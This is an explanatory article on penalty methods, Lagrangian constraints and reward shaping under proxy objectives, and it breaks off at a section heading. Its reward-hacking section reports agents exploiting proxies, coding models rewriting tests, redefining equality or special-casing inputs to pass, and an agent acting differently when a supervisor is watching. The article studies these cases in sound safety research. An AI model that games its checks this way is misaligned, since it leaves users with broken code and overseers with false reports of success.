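# Penalties, adaptive constraints and reward shaping when the objective is only a proxy

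## Objectives, constraints and proxies

Penalties, constraints and reward shaping are methods for steering an optimiser, which is any procedure that searches for whatever scores best on some measure. Engineers use them to keep a design within its budget or safety limits. Machine learning practitioners also use them because most systems train against a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended objective, which is often impossible or impractical to measure in full. An optimiser that pursues a proxy hard enough may find results that score well but that nobody wanted. The basic terms for describing these methods come from optimisation and reinforcement learning.

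### Optimising within limits

An optimisation problem has an objective, a function f(x) that gives every candidate solution x a number. The optimiser looks for the x with the lowest number, or the highest if more is better. A constraint is a requirement that x must also meet. With a single constraint the standard form is

minimise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ ε,

where g measures some property of the solution and ε is the level that the designer allows. A solution that meets every constraint is feasible. Any other is infeasible, and the amount by which g(x) exceeds ε is its violation. The answer to the problem is the best feasible solution, however well an infeasible one might score (in practice people tolerate tiny numerical violations).

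*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the example of an on-device model that does not ship if it exceeds its memory budget. Suppose the budget is 500 megabytes and there are three candidates: one with 95% accuracy that needs 900 megabytes, one with 93% that needs 480, and one with 90% that needs 300. The first is infeasible, so the 93% model is the best choice.

Now suppose the team would like to save memory but will use more for a good enough reason. A penalty on memory then makes sense. At 0.4 points of accuracy per 100 megabytes, the three models score 91.4, 91.1 and 88.8, and the largest wins. This is a good choice when memory is only a preference, but it is useless if the device has 500 megabytes. Much of the disagreement over penalties comes from this difference between preferences and hard limits, and Ramirez and colleagues criticize penalties only when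 they are used for non-negotiable requirements.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is optimisation by trial and error. At each step an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses actions. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected return, the sum of future rewards:

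G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes at the next step and as 8.1 if it comes two steps after that.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the model itself. The reward is usually zero until the response ends, when the model receives a single score. Developers almost always set γ to 1. A lower value would shrink the final score more for longer answers.

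The score can come from a reward model. Annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a separate network learns to give the preferred response the higher number. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so a lead of one point predicts that annotators will choose A about 73% of the time. For mathematics and programming there is often an automatic check instead. A program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs unit tests, short pieces of code that call the model's code and check what comes back. Some developers ask another language model to do the grading.

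Reward models and test suites are both proxies. A reward model predicts what annotators would prefer, but its predictions may be wrong for responses unlike those in its training data. A test suite covers only the cases its writers thought to include.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, made the difference between proxy and intention visible by giving each of their small grid environments two scores. The agent sees the reward, R. A hidden performance function, R*, captures what the designers want. In one environment, reaching the goal pays 50 and every step costs 1, but a box stands in the way. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, from which nothing can retrieve it, and R* deducts 10 for that. A route two steps longer pushes the box sideways and leaves it movable. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit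 Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the environment, gives the totals:

| Route | Visible reward R | Intended score R* |
|---|---|---|
| Box into the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Box to the side | 43 | 43 |

An agent that maximises R gains two points and loses eight of the ones that matter.

Leike and colleagues call this a specification problem, since R and R* differ. When the two are identical and the agent still does badly, they call it a robustness problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tested language models in the same environments, shows that such failures can be large. Agents averaged about 46 points on a navigation task and about −34 on one in which test conditions differed from training. R and R* were identical there, so a low score alone is not evidence of a bad objective.

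Reward hacking means earning high proxy reward without achieving the intended objective, and an exploit is a single way of doing so. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which a proxy is hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward, as happens with the two routes past the box.

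The older name for this problem is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once policymakers try to steer by it. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularised it in 1997, in the now familiar form that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot whose success may normally correlate with how much bleach it uses. A robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain.

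There is more than one mechanism at work, and *Embedded Agency* (2019), following David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, lists four:

- In the regressional kind the proxy is only imperfectly correlated with the goal, as height is with skill at basketball.
- In the extremal kind, hard optimisation reaches cases unlike those in which the correlation held.
- In the causal kind, proxy and goal share a common cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of informative answers, which tend to be both long and good, although making an answer longer does not make it better.
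- In the adversarial kind, the policy actively manipulates the proxy.

### The boat race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a short OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the historical example that later papers keep citing. OpenAI was training agents on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that this score would reflect the informal goal of finishing.

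The agent found an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle there, timing its passes to knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players.

It broke no rule. Nothing in the problem required the boat to finish or forbade it to crash, and the game counted the targets correctly. In the language of constraints, circling the lagoon was a feasible solution, and by the stated objective it was better than racing. (Yang and colleagues retell the story with a reward for winning as well. OpenAI's own account mentions only the targets.)

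### When breaking a known rule pays

Describing every such case as "the AI cheated" hides a difference that affects the remedy. The boat differs from the cars in Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship*. Sony's developers knew from the start that they did not want their racing agents to hit opponents, and they attached a negative reward to every collision. The remaining question was whether that penalty was the right size.

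OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of training environments for agents that must respect safety limits, uses the example of a self-driving car to show how a penalty can be too low. The car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving earns more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful driving completes four trips an hour at 10 each, while reckless driving completes six and has one collision. Any fine below 20 leaves the reckless car ahead, even if the operator detects and fines every collision.

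For the car, the operator can raise the fine, or can set an acceptable collision rate and keep adjusting the fine until the car meets it. Neither method would have fixed the problem in the boat race, because the reward did not include finishing. With a penalty for crashing, the boat might well have crashed less but stayed in the same lagoon.

Both repairs fail if the measure of violation is itself wrong. The US EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and ran the full emissions controls only during them. In normal driving the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard. The standard was known and exceeding it carried penalties, but the laboratory measured no violation, so a penalty based on that measurement would have been zero however large the fine. Leike and colleagues cite the scandal as the real-world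 counterpart of one of their environments, in which the agent loses points for stepping on a certain tile only while a supervisor is present, and can see whether one is.

### A coding model that can edit its tests

All of these failures can occur in a single coding model whose reward comes from tests it can edit. In the usual setup, as *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes it, the training environment supplies a snapshot of a software repository, a description of a problem in it and a hidden test suite, and passing the tests counts as solving the problem. The weakness, according to *Truthgate* (2026), is that common benchmarks run their tests on the repository the agent leaves behind, which the agent controls.

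*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem of a proxy objective to two files. One holds some numbers, a target and a blank for an arithmetic expression, and the other holds the test that checks the answer. Given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, an honest answer is 3 × 5 + 7. The model could also change the target to 15 and write 3 + 5 + 7, or rewrite the test so that it always reports success. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which is not used in training, is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. Reward hacking means getting a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and several models learned to do this in the experiments.

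A coding model can also exploit its proxy, as the boat did, without modifying any tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses the term "visible-test overfitting" for code that handles the sample inputs and expected strings in the tests and little else. *SpecBench* (2026) tries to measure the effect on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests exercise each feature in isolation, and a held-out set combines the features as a real user would. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the held-out set, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. *SpecBench* treats the gap as reward hacking. Some of it may be ordinary error, since code written without gaming the tests also fails on combinations that nobody tested. In either case, the visible test results overstate how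 well the code works for the user.

Once the user has put the tests and their expected outputs off limits, editing them breaks a rule as plain as the one against collisions, but it still raises the reward if the reward counts only passes. A developer might compare the test files before and after and penalize any change. That check would miss the altered target in the puzzle file. It could also miss several tricks that *Truthgate* reports from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tasks no legitimate solution can pass, so every pass is evidence of cheating. Besides modifying tests, models redefined what "equal" means in the code under test or wrote special cases for particular inputs.

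*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) built an environment that makes such exploits easy, and observed explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. *Coding or Cheating?* finds that on hard problems frontier models tend to obtain the answer instead of deriving it. Neither study shows how often this happens in everyday work, because both chose conditions that favour cheating, an open loophole in the first and very difficult tasks in the second. They do show that models are now capable of adversarially manipulating the proxy, which includes rewriting their own tests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left such manipulation out of its conclusions because the models of 2022 were too weak for it, and warned that its results might break down once models could manage it.

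### Six views on what to do

Researchers disagree about the remedy, though many of them would combine several of these:

- Charge a fixed price for each violation, as Sony AI did with collisions and as Ramirez and colleagues accept where the requirement is a soft preference.
- State the limit and let the price adjust until the system meets it, which is the position of Ramirez and colleagues for hard requirements and of Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, who want constrained reinforcement learning to be the standard framework for safe exploration.
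- Shape the reward so that it guides learning without changing which behaviour is best, an approach that Yang and colleagues recommend developing together with defences, since every added term gives the policy something new to exploit.
- Limit how far training pursues the proxy at all, in the spirit of Skalse and colleagues, who suggest treating learned rewards as aids to training and not as specifications to optimise.
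- Look for exploits and penalise each one on detection, a remedy that Khalifa and colleagues test and that Gabor and colleagues make more plausible by showing that a language-model judge catches the unambiguous cases well.
- Remove the opportunity or change what training teaches, whether by isolating the agent from its reward signal, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes, or by inoculation prompting, which Khalifa and colleagues also try and which tells the model during training that the exploit is permitted, then drops that instruction when the model goes into use.

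## Fixed penalties: putting a price on violation

A fixed penalty method replaces a constraint with a penalty for violating it. The designer adds the penalty to the objective, with a weight chosen in advance, and minimises the total. Infeasible solutions are still available, but the penalty raises their total.

Ramirez and colleagues oppose fixed penalties for hard requirements, but they fairly explain why deep learning practitioners like them. Adding the penalty to the objective gives a single number, which ordinary training code can minimise using only its gradient, the set of slopes that shows which way is downhill. Each training step takes about as much computation as it would without the penalty, because the gradient of the whole sum is computed at once.

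Simplicity is also an advantage outside deep learning. *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms* (Kalyanmoy Deb, 1998; journal version 2000) calls penalties the most popular way to handle constraints in genetic algorithms. It also cites a comparison by Michalewicz and Schoenauer, who concluded that a plain fixed penalty was more robust than more sophisticated methods, which often worked well on some problems but badly on others.

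A penalty also suits a preference rather than a strict requirement, such as saving memory in the earlier example. The most common case in deep learning is regularisation, which penalises large values in a neural network's parameters. Developers want these values to be small but have no particular limit in mind.

### Courant's springs

The idea comes from mechanics. In *Variational Methods for the Solution of Problems of Equilibrium and Vibrations*, a 1941 lecture published in 1943, Richard Courant considered a membrane such as a drumhead. Clamping the rim constrains its displacement v to zero. Courant instead left the rim free and added an energy term, γ times the integral of v² along the rim, as if springs were pulling it back to zero. A membrane settles where its energy is lowest, so a large γ keeps the rim's displacement small. As γ grows without limit, the condition at the rim approaches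 that of the clamped membrane. Courant wrote that rigid constraints are "only idealized limiting cases of very large restoring forces".

*Finite element methods for elastic contact* (Gustafsson and Stenberg, 2025) notes that this lecture is widely regarded as the starting point of the penalty method in optimisation.

### The quadratic penalty

A very small problem is enough to show how the method behaves: minimise x² subject to x ≥ 1. Without the constraint the answer is 0, and with it the answer is 1. The violation is 1 − x when x is below 1, and zero otherwise. Like Courant's springs, the quadratic penalty charges for the square of the violation:

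F(x) = x² + (μ/2)(1 − x)² when x < 1, and F(x) = x² when x ≥ 1.

Below 1 the slope of F is 2x − μ(1 − x), which is zero at

x = μ/(μ + 2).

A weight of μ = 10 gives 0.833, 100 gives 0.980 and 1,000 gives 0.998. The answer gets closer to 1 but never reaches it, because a very small violation adds almost no penalty. At μ = 100, moving from 1 to 0.999 lowers the objective by about 0.002 and adds a penalty of 0.00005.

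Raising μ reduces the error but makes the problem harder to solve numerically. Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, repeatedly moves x downhill by the slope times a step size. When x is below 1, the slope of F changes at a rate of μ + 2, so x can settle there only if the step size is under 2/(μ + 2). Above 1, the slope changes at a rate of only 2, so a step size that small makes progress slow. Starting from x = 10 with μ = 10, the largest safe step size gets x down to 1 in six steps. With μ = 10,000, it takes more than 5,700. A problem with such unequal curvatures is called ill-conditioned.

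The classical remedy, as Deb describes it, is to start with a small penalty weight, raise it in stages, and begin each new search from the previous solution.

In some applications, no penalty weight works well. Gustafsson and Stenberg study the simulation of elastic bodies in contact. A program divides the bodies into a mesh of small elements, and penalty springs hold the touching surfaces together. Soft springs let the surfaces separate, while stiff springs increase the error from the mesh and worsen the conditioning. In a simplified test problem, even with the recommended stiffness, halving the size of the elements reduced the error by a factor of only about 1.4. Nitsche's method, which adds terms so that the exact solution satisfies the equations, reduced it by a factor of 2.

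### Exact penalties

The designer can also charge in proportion to the violation itself:

F(x) = x² + w(1 − x) when x < 1, and F(x) = x² when x ≥ 1.

Below x = 1, the slope of F is now 2x − w, which is zero at x = w/2. A weight of 1 therefore gives x = 0.5. Any weight of 2 or more gives x = 1, because F then falls until x = 1 and rises after it. Optimisation researchers call such a penalty exact because a finite weight gives the constrained answer with no error.

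The threshold is 2 because that is the slope of x² at the boundary. Moving a small distance d below 1 lowers the objective by about 2d and adds a penalty of wd, so it reduces the total only if w is less than 2. This slope is also the constraint's multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable objective falls as the requirement is relaxed. Relaxing the requirement from 1 to 0.99 lowers that objective from 1 to 0.9801, or about 2 units per unit of relaxation.

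The drawback of an exact penalty is the kink it puts in F. With w = 10, the slope of F jumps from −8 just below 1 to +2 just above it, so gradient descent with a fixed step size hops back and forth across the kink. Convergence requires shrinking steps or an optimiser that handles kinks in some other way.

### Barriers

Penalties let the search run outside the feasible region and push it back. A barrier keeps the search inside from the start, by adding a term that grows without limit near the boundary. The usual choice is a logarithm:

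F(x) = x² − t ln(x − 1), for x > 1 only.

As x approaches 1 from above, ln(x − 1) falls towards minus infinity, so F rises towards plus infinity. The slope is 2x − t/(x − 1), which is zero at x = (1 + √(1 + 2t))/2. As the designer reduces t in stages, the minimum moves closer to the boundary at x = 1.

| Quadratic penalty | Proportional penalty | Logarithmic barrier |
|---|---|---|
| μ = 10: x = 0.833 | w = 1: x = 0.5 | t = 1: x = 1.366 |
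| μ = 100: x = 0.980 | w = 2: x = 1 | t = 0.1: x = 1.048 |
| μ = 1,000: x = 0.998 | w = 10: x = 1 | t = 0.01: x = 1.005 |

Every answer in the barrier column is feasible, so an engineer who stops early still has a usable design. But the search has to start from a feasible point with some room around it, which may be hard to find.

Shanno (2012) traces the barrier to an unpublished manuscript that Ragnar Frisch wrote in 1955. Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick developed the theory and computation in 1968. Stephen Wright explains that their method combined the barrier with a quadratic penalty for equalities, because an equality such as x = 1 has no interior, which a barrier needs. Margaret Wright (2005), in *The interior-point revolution in optimization*, recounts that barrier methods were widespread in the 1960s but nearly forgotten in the 1970s, when newer methods seemed more efficient. Interior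 methods have since returned and are now used throughout optimisation.

### When one fixed weight is enough

Deep learning papers often use a simpler formula than any of these, adding a weighted copy of the constraint function itself without the cut-off at zero. In the running example, the total is x² + c(1 − x) for every x, so the penalty term becomes negative when x is above 1. The minimum is at x = c/2. A weight of 2 gives the right answer and a weight of 1 gives 0.5, as before, but a weight of 3 now gives 1.5, with an objective of 2.25 where 1 was possible. Ramirez and colleagues criticize this formula and exempt the classical penalties, which apply only when the constraint is violated.

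A standard result, which they also prove, supports fixed penalties. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. Suppose the objective and the inequality constraints are convex, any equality constraints are linear (plus perhaps a constant), and the constrained problem has a solution with multipliers. If the designer uses those multipliers as the fixed weights, the constrained solution also minimises the weighted sum.

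The example shows why. At x = 1 the objective has a slope of 2 and the penalty term, with a weight of 2, has a slope of −2, so their sum is flat there. Every flat point of a convex function is a minimum, so x = 1 minimizes the sum. Without convexity, a flat point may be a local maximum, and Ramirez and colleagues give an example with a cosine in which every fixed weight fails.

Even in the convex case, the constrained solution may not be the only point that minimises the weighted sum. If the objective is x rather than x², the multiplier is 1 and the weighted sum is x + (1 − x), which equals 1 everywhere, so every x is a minimiser, including the infeasible ones. The designer also has to know the multiplier, which normally comes from solving the constrained problem, and may need a new weight when the limit changes. With the objective x², if the requirement changes to x ≥ 2, a weight of 2 still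 gives x = 1, and the correct weight is now 4.

### Constraint handling in evolutionary search

Evolutionary algorithms, including genetic algorithms, work with a population of candidates. In each generation the algorithm ranks the candidates, keeps the better ones, and makes new ones by combining the survivors or altering them at random. The basic procedure needs no gradient, but it doesn't handle constraints, so the designer has to add them, usually by changing how candidates are ranked.

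The easiest way to enforce a constraint is to reject every infeasible candidate and generate another. *Constraint-Handling* (2010), a set of university lecture slides, calls this the death penalty. It needs no penalty weight, but it treats a candidate that narrowly misses the limit the same as one that misses it by a wide margin. If no candidate is feasible at the start, the algorithm therefore has no information to guide its search.

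Deb keeps infeasible candidates and compares them in pairs by three rules:

- A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
- Of two feasible candidates, the one with the better objective wins.
- Of two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins.

The rules can also be written as a single score, where lower is better. A feasible candidate scores f(x). An infeasible one scores its violation plus the objective value of the worst feasible candidate in the population. Suppose the population in the x² problem is 0.5, 0.9, 1.2 and 3. The feasible candidates 1.2 and 3 score 1.44 and 9, and the infeasible candidates 0.9 and 0.5 score 9.1 and 9.5.

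The method never compares the objective with the violation, so there is no weight to choose. Deb adds a practical argument: an engineer who finds that a beam design breaks a constraint will not bother to work out what the design would cost. The method needs a population to compare, so it does not carry over to classical methods that improve one point at a time.

Deb tested the rules on a problem whose feasible region is a thin crescent, about 0.7% of the search space. He also ran the same genetic algorithm with an older scheme by Powell and Skolnick, which also ranks feasible candidates first but combines the objective with a weighted penalty to score infeasible ones. With the older scheme and a weight of 1, the algorithm found no feasible solution in 11 of 50 runs. In one of those 11, the population settled on an infeasible point close to the unconstrained minimum. With Deb's rules, the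 algorithm found a feasible solution in all 50 runs.

His result on a welded beam is harder to interpret. The task is to choose four dimensions to minimise cost under five constraints, and the best known cost is 2.38. With an ordinary penalty of weight 1, 13 of 50 runs found no feasible design and only three came within 10% of the best known cost. With larger weights, every run found a feasible design, but in most cases the best cost was more than 50% too high. With Deb's rules, all 50 runs came within 0.1%. But Deb had also switched from coding the dimensions as bit strings to using real numbers, and had added ways of keeping the population diverse. When he combined the rules with bit strings, the best cost was 3.82, about 60% too high, so the rules were not the only reason for the improvement.

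Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, start from the observation that a penalty weight affects this kind of search only through the ranking. With the quadratic penalty from earlier, the four candidates rank as follows:

| Candidate | Objective | Violation | Rank at μ = 1 | Rank at μ = 200 | Rank at μ = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
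| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Below a weight of about 4.7, the order is the same as if there were no constraint, which Runarsson and Yao call underpenalisation. Above about 1,640, in what they call overpenalisation, the order is the one that Deb's rules give, and the objective does not affect any comparison involving an infeasible candidate. Only weights in between combine the objective and the constraint violation, and the limits of that range change from one generation to the next as the population changes.

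Their own method, stochastic ranking, sets the balance directly:

1. Calculate the objective and the violation of every candidate, and put the candidates in random order.
2. Go down the list comparing neighbours. If both are feasible, compare them by objective.
3. If at least one is infeasible, compare them by objective with probability P, and otherwise by violation.
4. Swap the two if they are in the wrong order, and go on to the next pair.
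5. Repeat the sweep until one passes without a swap, or until the number of sweeps reaches a set limit.
6. Keep the top of the list as parents of the next generation. Runarsson and Yao kept 30 out of 200.

With P = 0, feasible candidates always come first, and with P = 1, the constraint has no effect. Runarsson and Yao mostly used 0.45. When the candidates at 0.9 and 3 are compared in the list, 0.9 therefore wins on its better objective 45% of the time. A candidate at −4 always loses to 3 because it is worse on both measures.

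Infeasible candidates are allowed to win some comparisons because they can lead to better feasible ones. Runarsson and Yao describe infeasible regions as bridges between feasible ones. Suppose we want to minimize (x − 5)² and the feasible values run from 0 to 1 and from 4.5 to 6. A population in the lower range must cross a gap of 3.5 to reach the upper one. If the algorithm rejects infeasible candidates, a single random change must cover the gap. Under Deb's rules, a candidate at 1.5 may enter the population, but it loses to every feasible rival. Under stochastic ranking, it wins 45% of its comparisons with candidates in the lower range, so some of its descendants may reach 2, then 3, and eventually the upper range.

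Their experiments support this, with 30 runs on each of 13 benchmark problems. Setting P = 0 gave worse results than P = 0.45 on six problems and about the same on the other seven. One of the six has a feasible region of small, separate spheres, where bridges should matter most. Raising P to 0.475 improved most of the results further, but on one problem only 6 of the 30 runs found any feasible solution.

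To check that the ranking was responsible for the results, Runarsson and Yao ran the same evolutionary algorithm with a penalty whose weight grew on a preset schedule. Stochastic ranking did better on every measure for ten of the problems, tied on one, and had mixed results on two. They point out that such a schedule starts with a low weight, which draws the population towards the unconstrained optimum. If the constrained optimum is elsewhere, the search starts in the wrong direction.

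### Weights that are too low or too high

When the penalty weight is too low, violating the constraint improves the objective by more than the penalty it adds. In the x² problem with a proportional penalty of weight 1, moving from 1 to 0.5 adds 0.5 in penalty but reduces x² by 0.75. A better optimiser doesn't help, because it only finds 0.5 more precisely. A penalty on detected test tampering by a coding model is also weaker than its nominal size, because undetected tampering isn't penalised.

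A weight can become too low without anyone changing it. If a team rescales its objective from x² to 10x², the threshold for an exact penalty rises from 2 to 20. A weight of 5, which used to give x = 1, now gives x = 0.25. This is one reason weights rarely transfer from one network or dataset to another, a problem Ramirez and colleagues warn about.

When the weight is too high and even good behaviour carries some risk of a violation, the best policy may be to do nothing. If the self-driving car that earns 40 an hour by driving carefully still has one collision every 1,000 hours, a fine of 50,000 per collision averages 50 an hour. Careful driving then nets −10 an hour, which is worse than the zero from staying parked. This cannot happen in the x² problem, because a feasible solution incurs no penalty.

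With those numbers, any fine between about 20 and 40,000 is workable. The range is much narrower for a system that is still learning. If the car's most careful driving so far leads to a collision every hour, any fine above 40 makes parking its best option, and it gets no practice while parked.

Evolutionary search has its own version of this problem. Deb attributes the poor welded beam designs found at high penalty weights to the advantage that the first feasible design has over all the others. Unless different feasible designs turn up soon, the population converges on that one, however expensive it is.

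Developers usually find a workable penalty weight by trial and error, and in deep learning each trial is a training run. Ramirez and colleagues describe an experiment in which at least half of a network's connections had to be zero. The search started with one weight that removed too few connections and another that removed too many, then repeatedly halved the interval between them. After five more training runs, it found a network that met the requirement without losing accuracy unnecessarily. In another task, which required 70% of a classifier's predictions to fall in one class, only a narrow range of weights gave acceptable results.

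Part of the difficulty in these experiments is that the penalty formula has no cut-off, so it keeps rewarding the network for removing connections after it has met the target. A penalty on violation alone would be zero once the target was met. The developer would still have to find a high enough weight, and with several constraints would have to tune the weights together, since changing one alters the effect of the others.

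## Adaptive weights: setting a limit and letting the price follow

In an adaptive method, the designer chooses a limit, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty weight until the solution meets it. The weight rises while the solution breaks the limit and falls when there is room to spare.

Ramirez and colleagues favour this approach for hard requirements. They argue that a limit such as "at least half of the connections must be zero" has a clear meaning on any network, whereas a weight of 0.22 means nothing by itself. They also worry about accountability, because a team that turns a requirement into a penalty has to check afterwards whether the model meets it, and by then may accept a small breach because accuracy is better. Finally, they argue mathematically that, for some problems, no fixed weight gives the right answer.

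### A problem that defeats the weighted sum

Their example, adapted from two 2021 blog posts by Degrave and Korshunova, is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit. As x increases, the cosine falls from 1 to 0 and the sine rises from 0 to 1, so the best choice is the largest x that the limit allows. With a limit of 0.5, the best x is π/6 (about 0.524), where the cosine is about 0.866.

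The weighted sum is cos x + c sin x, where c is the weight. It equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2, and it is concave between them, so the minimum is always at one of the ends. When c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the sine is 1, which exceeds the limit. When c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which meets the limit but has the worst possible objective, and when c is exactly 1 the two ends tie.

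The constraint's multiplier at the solution is 0.577, but using it as the weight does not help. The weighted sum then has zero slope at π/6, as it would in a convex problem, but π/6 is its highest point. The sum is 1.155 there, compared with 1 at x = 0 and 0.577 at π/2.

A fixed-weight penalty does solve this problem if it applies only to the violation. Suppose we minimize cos x plus w times the amount by which sin x exceeds 0.5. At π/2 the penalty is 0.5w, so when w is above about 1.73, the total there exceeds the 0.866 at π/6, and the minimum is at π/6. The example therefore shows a problem with the weighted sum but not with fixed weights in general.

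### The evidence on tuning

In the sparsity experiment, a starting weight of 0.001 left 84.5% of the network's connections in place, and a starting weight of 1 left 25.3%. After five more runs, the search ended at a weight of 0.221, which left 50.5%, within half a percentage point of the target. According to Ramirez and colleagues, an adaptive weight needs only one run. Needing fewer runs would matter for a large model, but this was a small network for recognising handwritten digits. All seven versions scored at least 99.96% on the training data, so a team that had stopped at the first one that met the constraint would have lost almost nothing on that measure.

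The classification experiment shows a clearer difference. It had 200 data points in two equal classes, and 70% of predictions had to fall in the first class. That meant 140 predictions for a class with only 100 members, so at least 40 had to be wrong and accuracy could not exceed 80%. Of the 20 fixed weights that Ramirez and colleagues tried, only one, 2.15, gave a compromise, with 76% of predictions in the first class and 74% accuracy. Smaller weights left the split at about 50%, and larger ones put nearly everything in one class.

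With an adaptive weight, the developer chooses a step size for the weight's updates instead of the weight itself. Fifteen of the 20 step sizes, from about 0.002 to 100, came within a quarter of a percentage point of the 70% target, with about 80% accuracy. Smaller step sizes were still short of the target after 10,000 steps.

A count of predictions has no useful gradient, so both methods trained the classifier on a smooth substitute, the average predicted probability. But updating the adaptive weight requires only the constraint's value, not its gradient, so the adaptive method could use the true count for that step. This was an advantage over the fixed penalty, which used only the substitute.

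The extra computation was small, about 5% per run in the classification task and under 2% in the sparsity task.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a moderately tuned penalty is often good enough in practice. Where the constraint has a simple structure, they prefer to enforce it directly, for example by moving each infeasible solution to the nearest feasible point or by building the requirement into the network's architecture. For large networks whose constraints lack such structure, they recommend trying adaptive weights first. They warn that a model may satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data, though a penalty has the same weakness.

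### How the multiplier finds the price

The standard adaptive method is the Lagrangian method, whose simplest form goes back to Arrow, Hurwicz and Uzawa in 1958. For the problem of minimising x² subject to x ≥ 1, the Lagrangian is

L(x, λ) = x² + λ(1 − x),

where the multiplier λ is at least zero. The algorithm alternates between two updates:

1. Hold λ fixed and find the x that minimises L, which here is λ/2.
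2. Add the violation, 1 − x, times a step size η to λ. If x is above 1 this lowers λ, but never below zero.

With η = 1 and λ = 0 at the start, the first rounds are:

| Round | λ | x | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

The multiplier approaches 2, the correct value, and x approaches 1. If the designer later changes the requirement to x ≥ 2, the multiplier rises from 2 to 3, 3.5 and 3.75, approaching the new correct value of 4.

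The step size still matters. With step size η, each round multiplies the distance between λ and 2 by 1 − η/2. A step size of 2 therefore reaches 2 in one round, while a step size of 3 overshoots and gives 0, 3, 1.5, 2.25. With a step size of 4, λ alternates between 0 and 4 indefinitely. Rescaling the objective to 10x² raises the correct value of λ to 20, and a step size of 1 then closes only 5% of the remaining distance per round. The designer may therefore still need some trial and error to choose the step size. But Ramirez and colleagues point out that a bad fixed weight can mean solving the wrong problem, whereas a bad step size usually means solving the right one slowly or unstably.

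Training a neural network to a minimum before every multiplier update would take far too long, so deep learning methods usually take a single gradient step on the network's parameters before each update.

### The augmented Lagrangian

In 1969 Magnus Hestenes and Michael Powell proposed adding a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian. The result is the augmented Lagrangian. For x² it is

x² + λ(1 − x) + (μ/2)(1 − x)²,

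at least for x near or below 1. (For inequalities, the formula switches the penalty off once x is far enough inside the feasible region.) Its minimum is at x = (λ + μ)/(2 + μ), and the usual step size for the multiplier is μ itself. With μ = 10:

| Round | λ | x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 1.667 | 0.972 |
| 3 | 1.944 | 0.995 |
| 4 | 1.991 | 0.999 |

The first round is the ordinary quadratic penalty and has the same error. Later rounds remove that error without raising μ. By the fourth round, x is closer to 1 than it would be using the quadratic penalty alone with a weight of 1,000, and the problem remains far better conditioned.

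Courant's springs help explain this. A spring anchored at 1 exerts no force there, so x settles short of 1. Apart from a constant, the two added terms equal (μ/2)(1 + λ/μ − x)², which is the energy of a spring anchored at 1 + λ/μ. Each multiplier update moves the anchor further out. When λ reaches 2, the anchor is at 1.2, and the spring's pull at x = 1 balances the slope of x².

### Why multipliers oscillate

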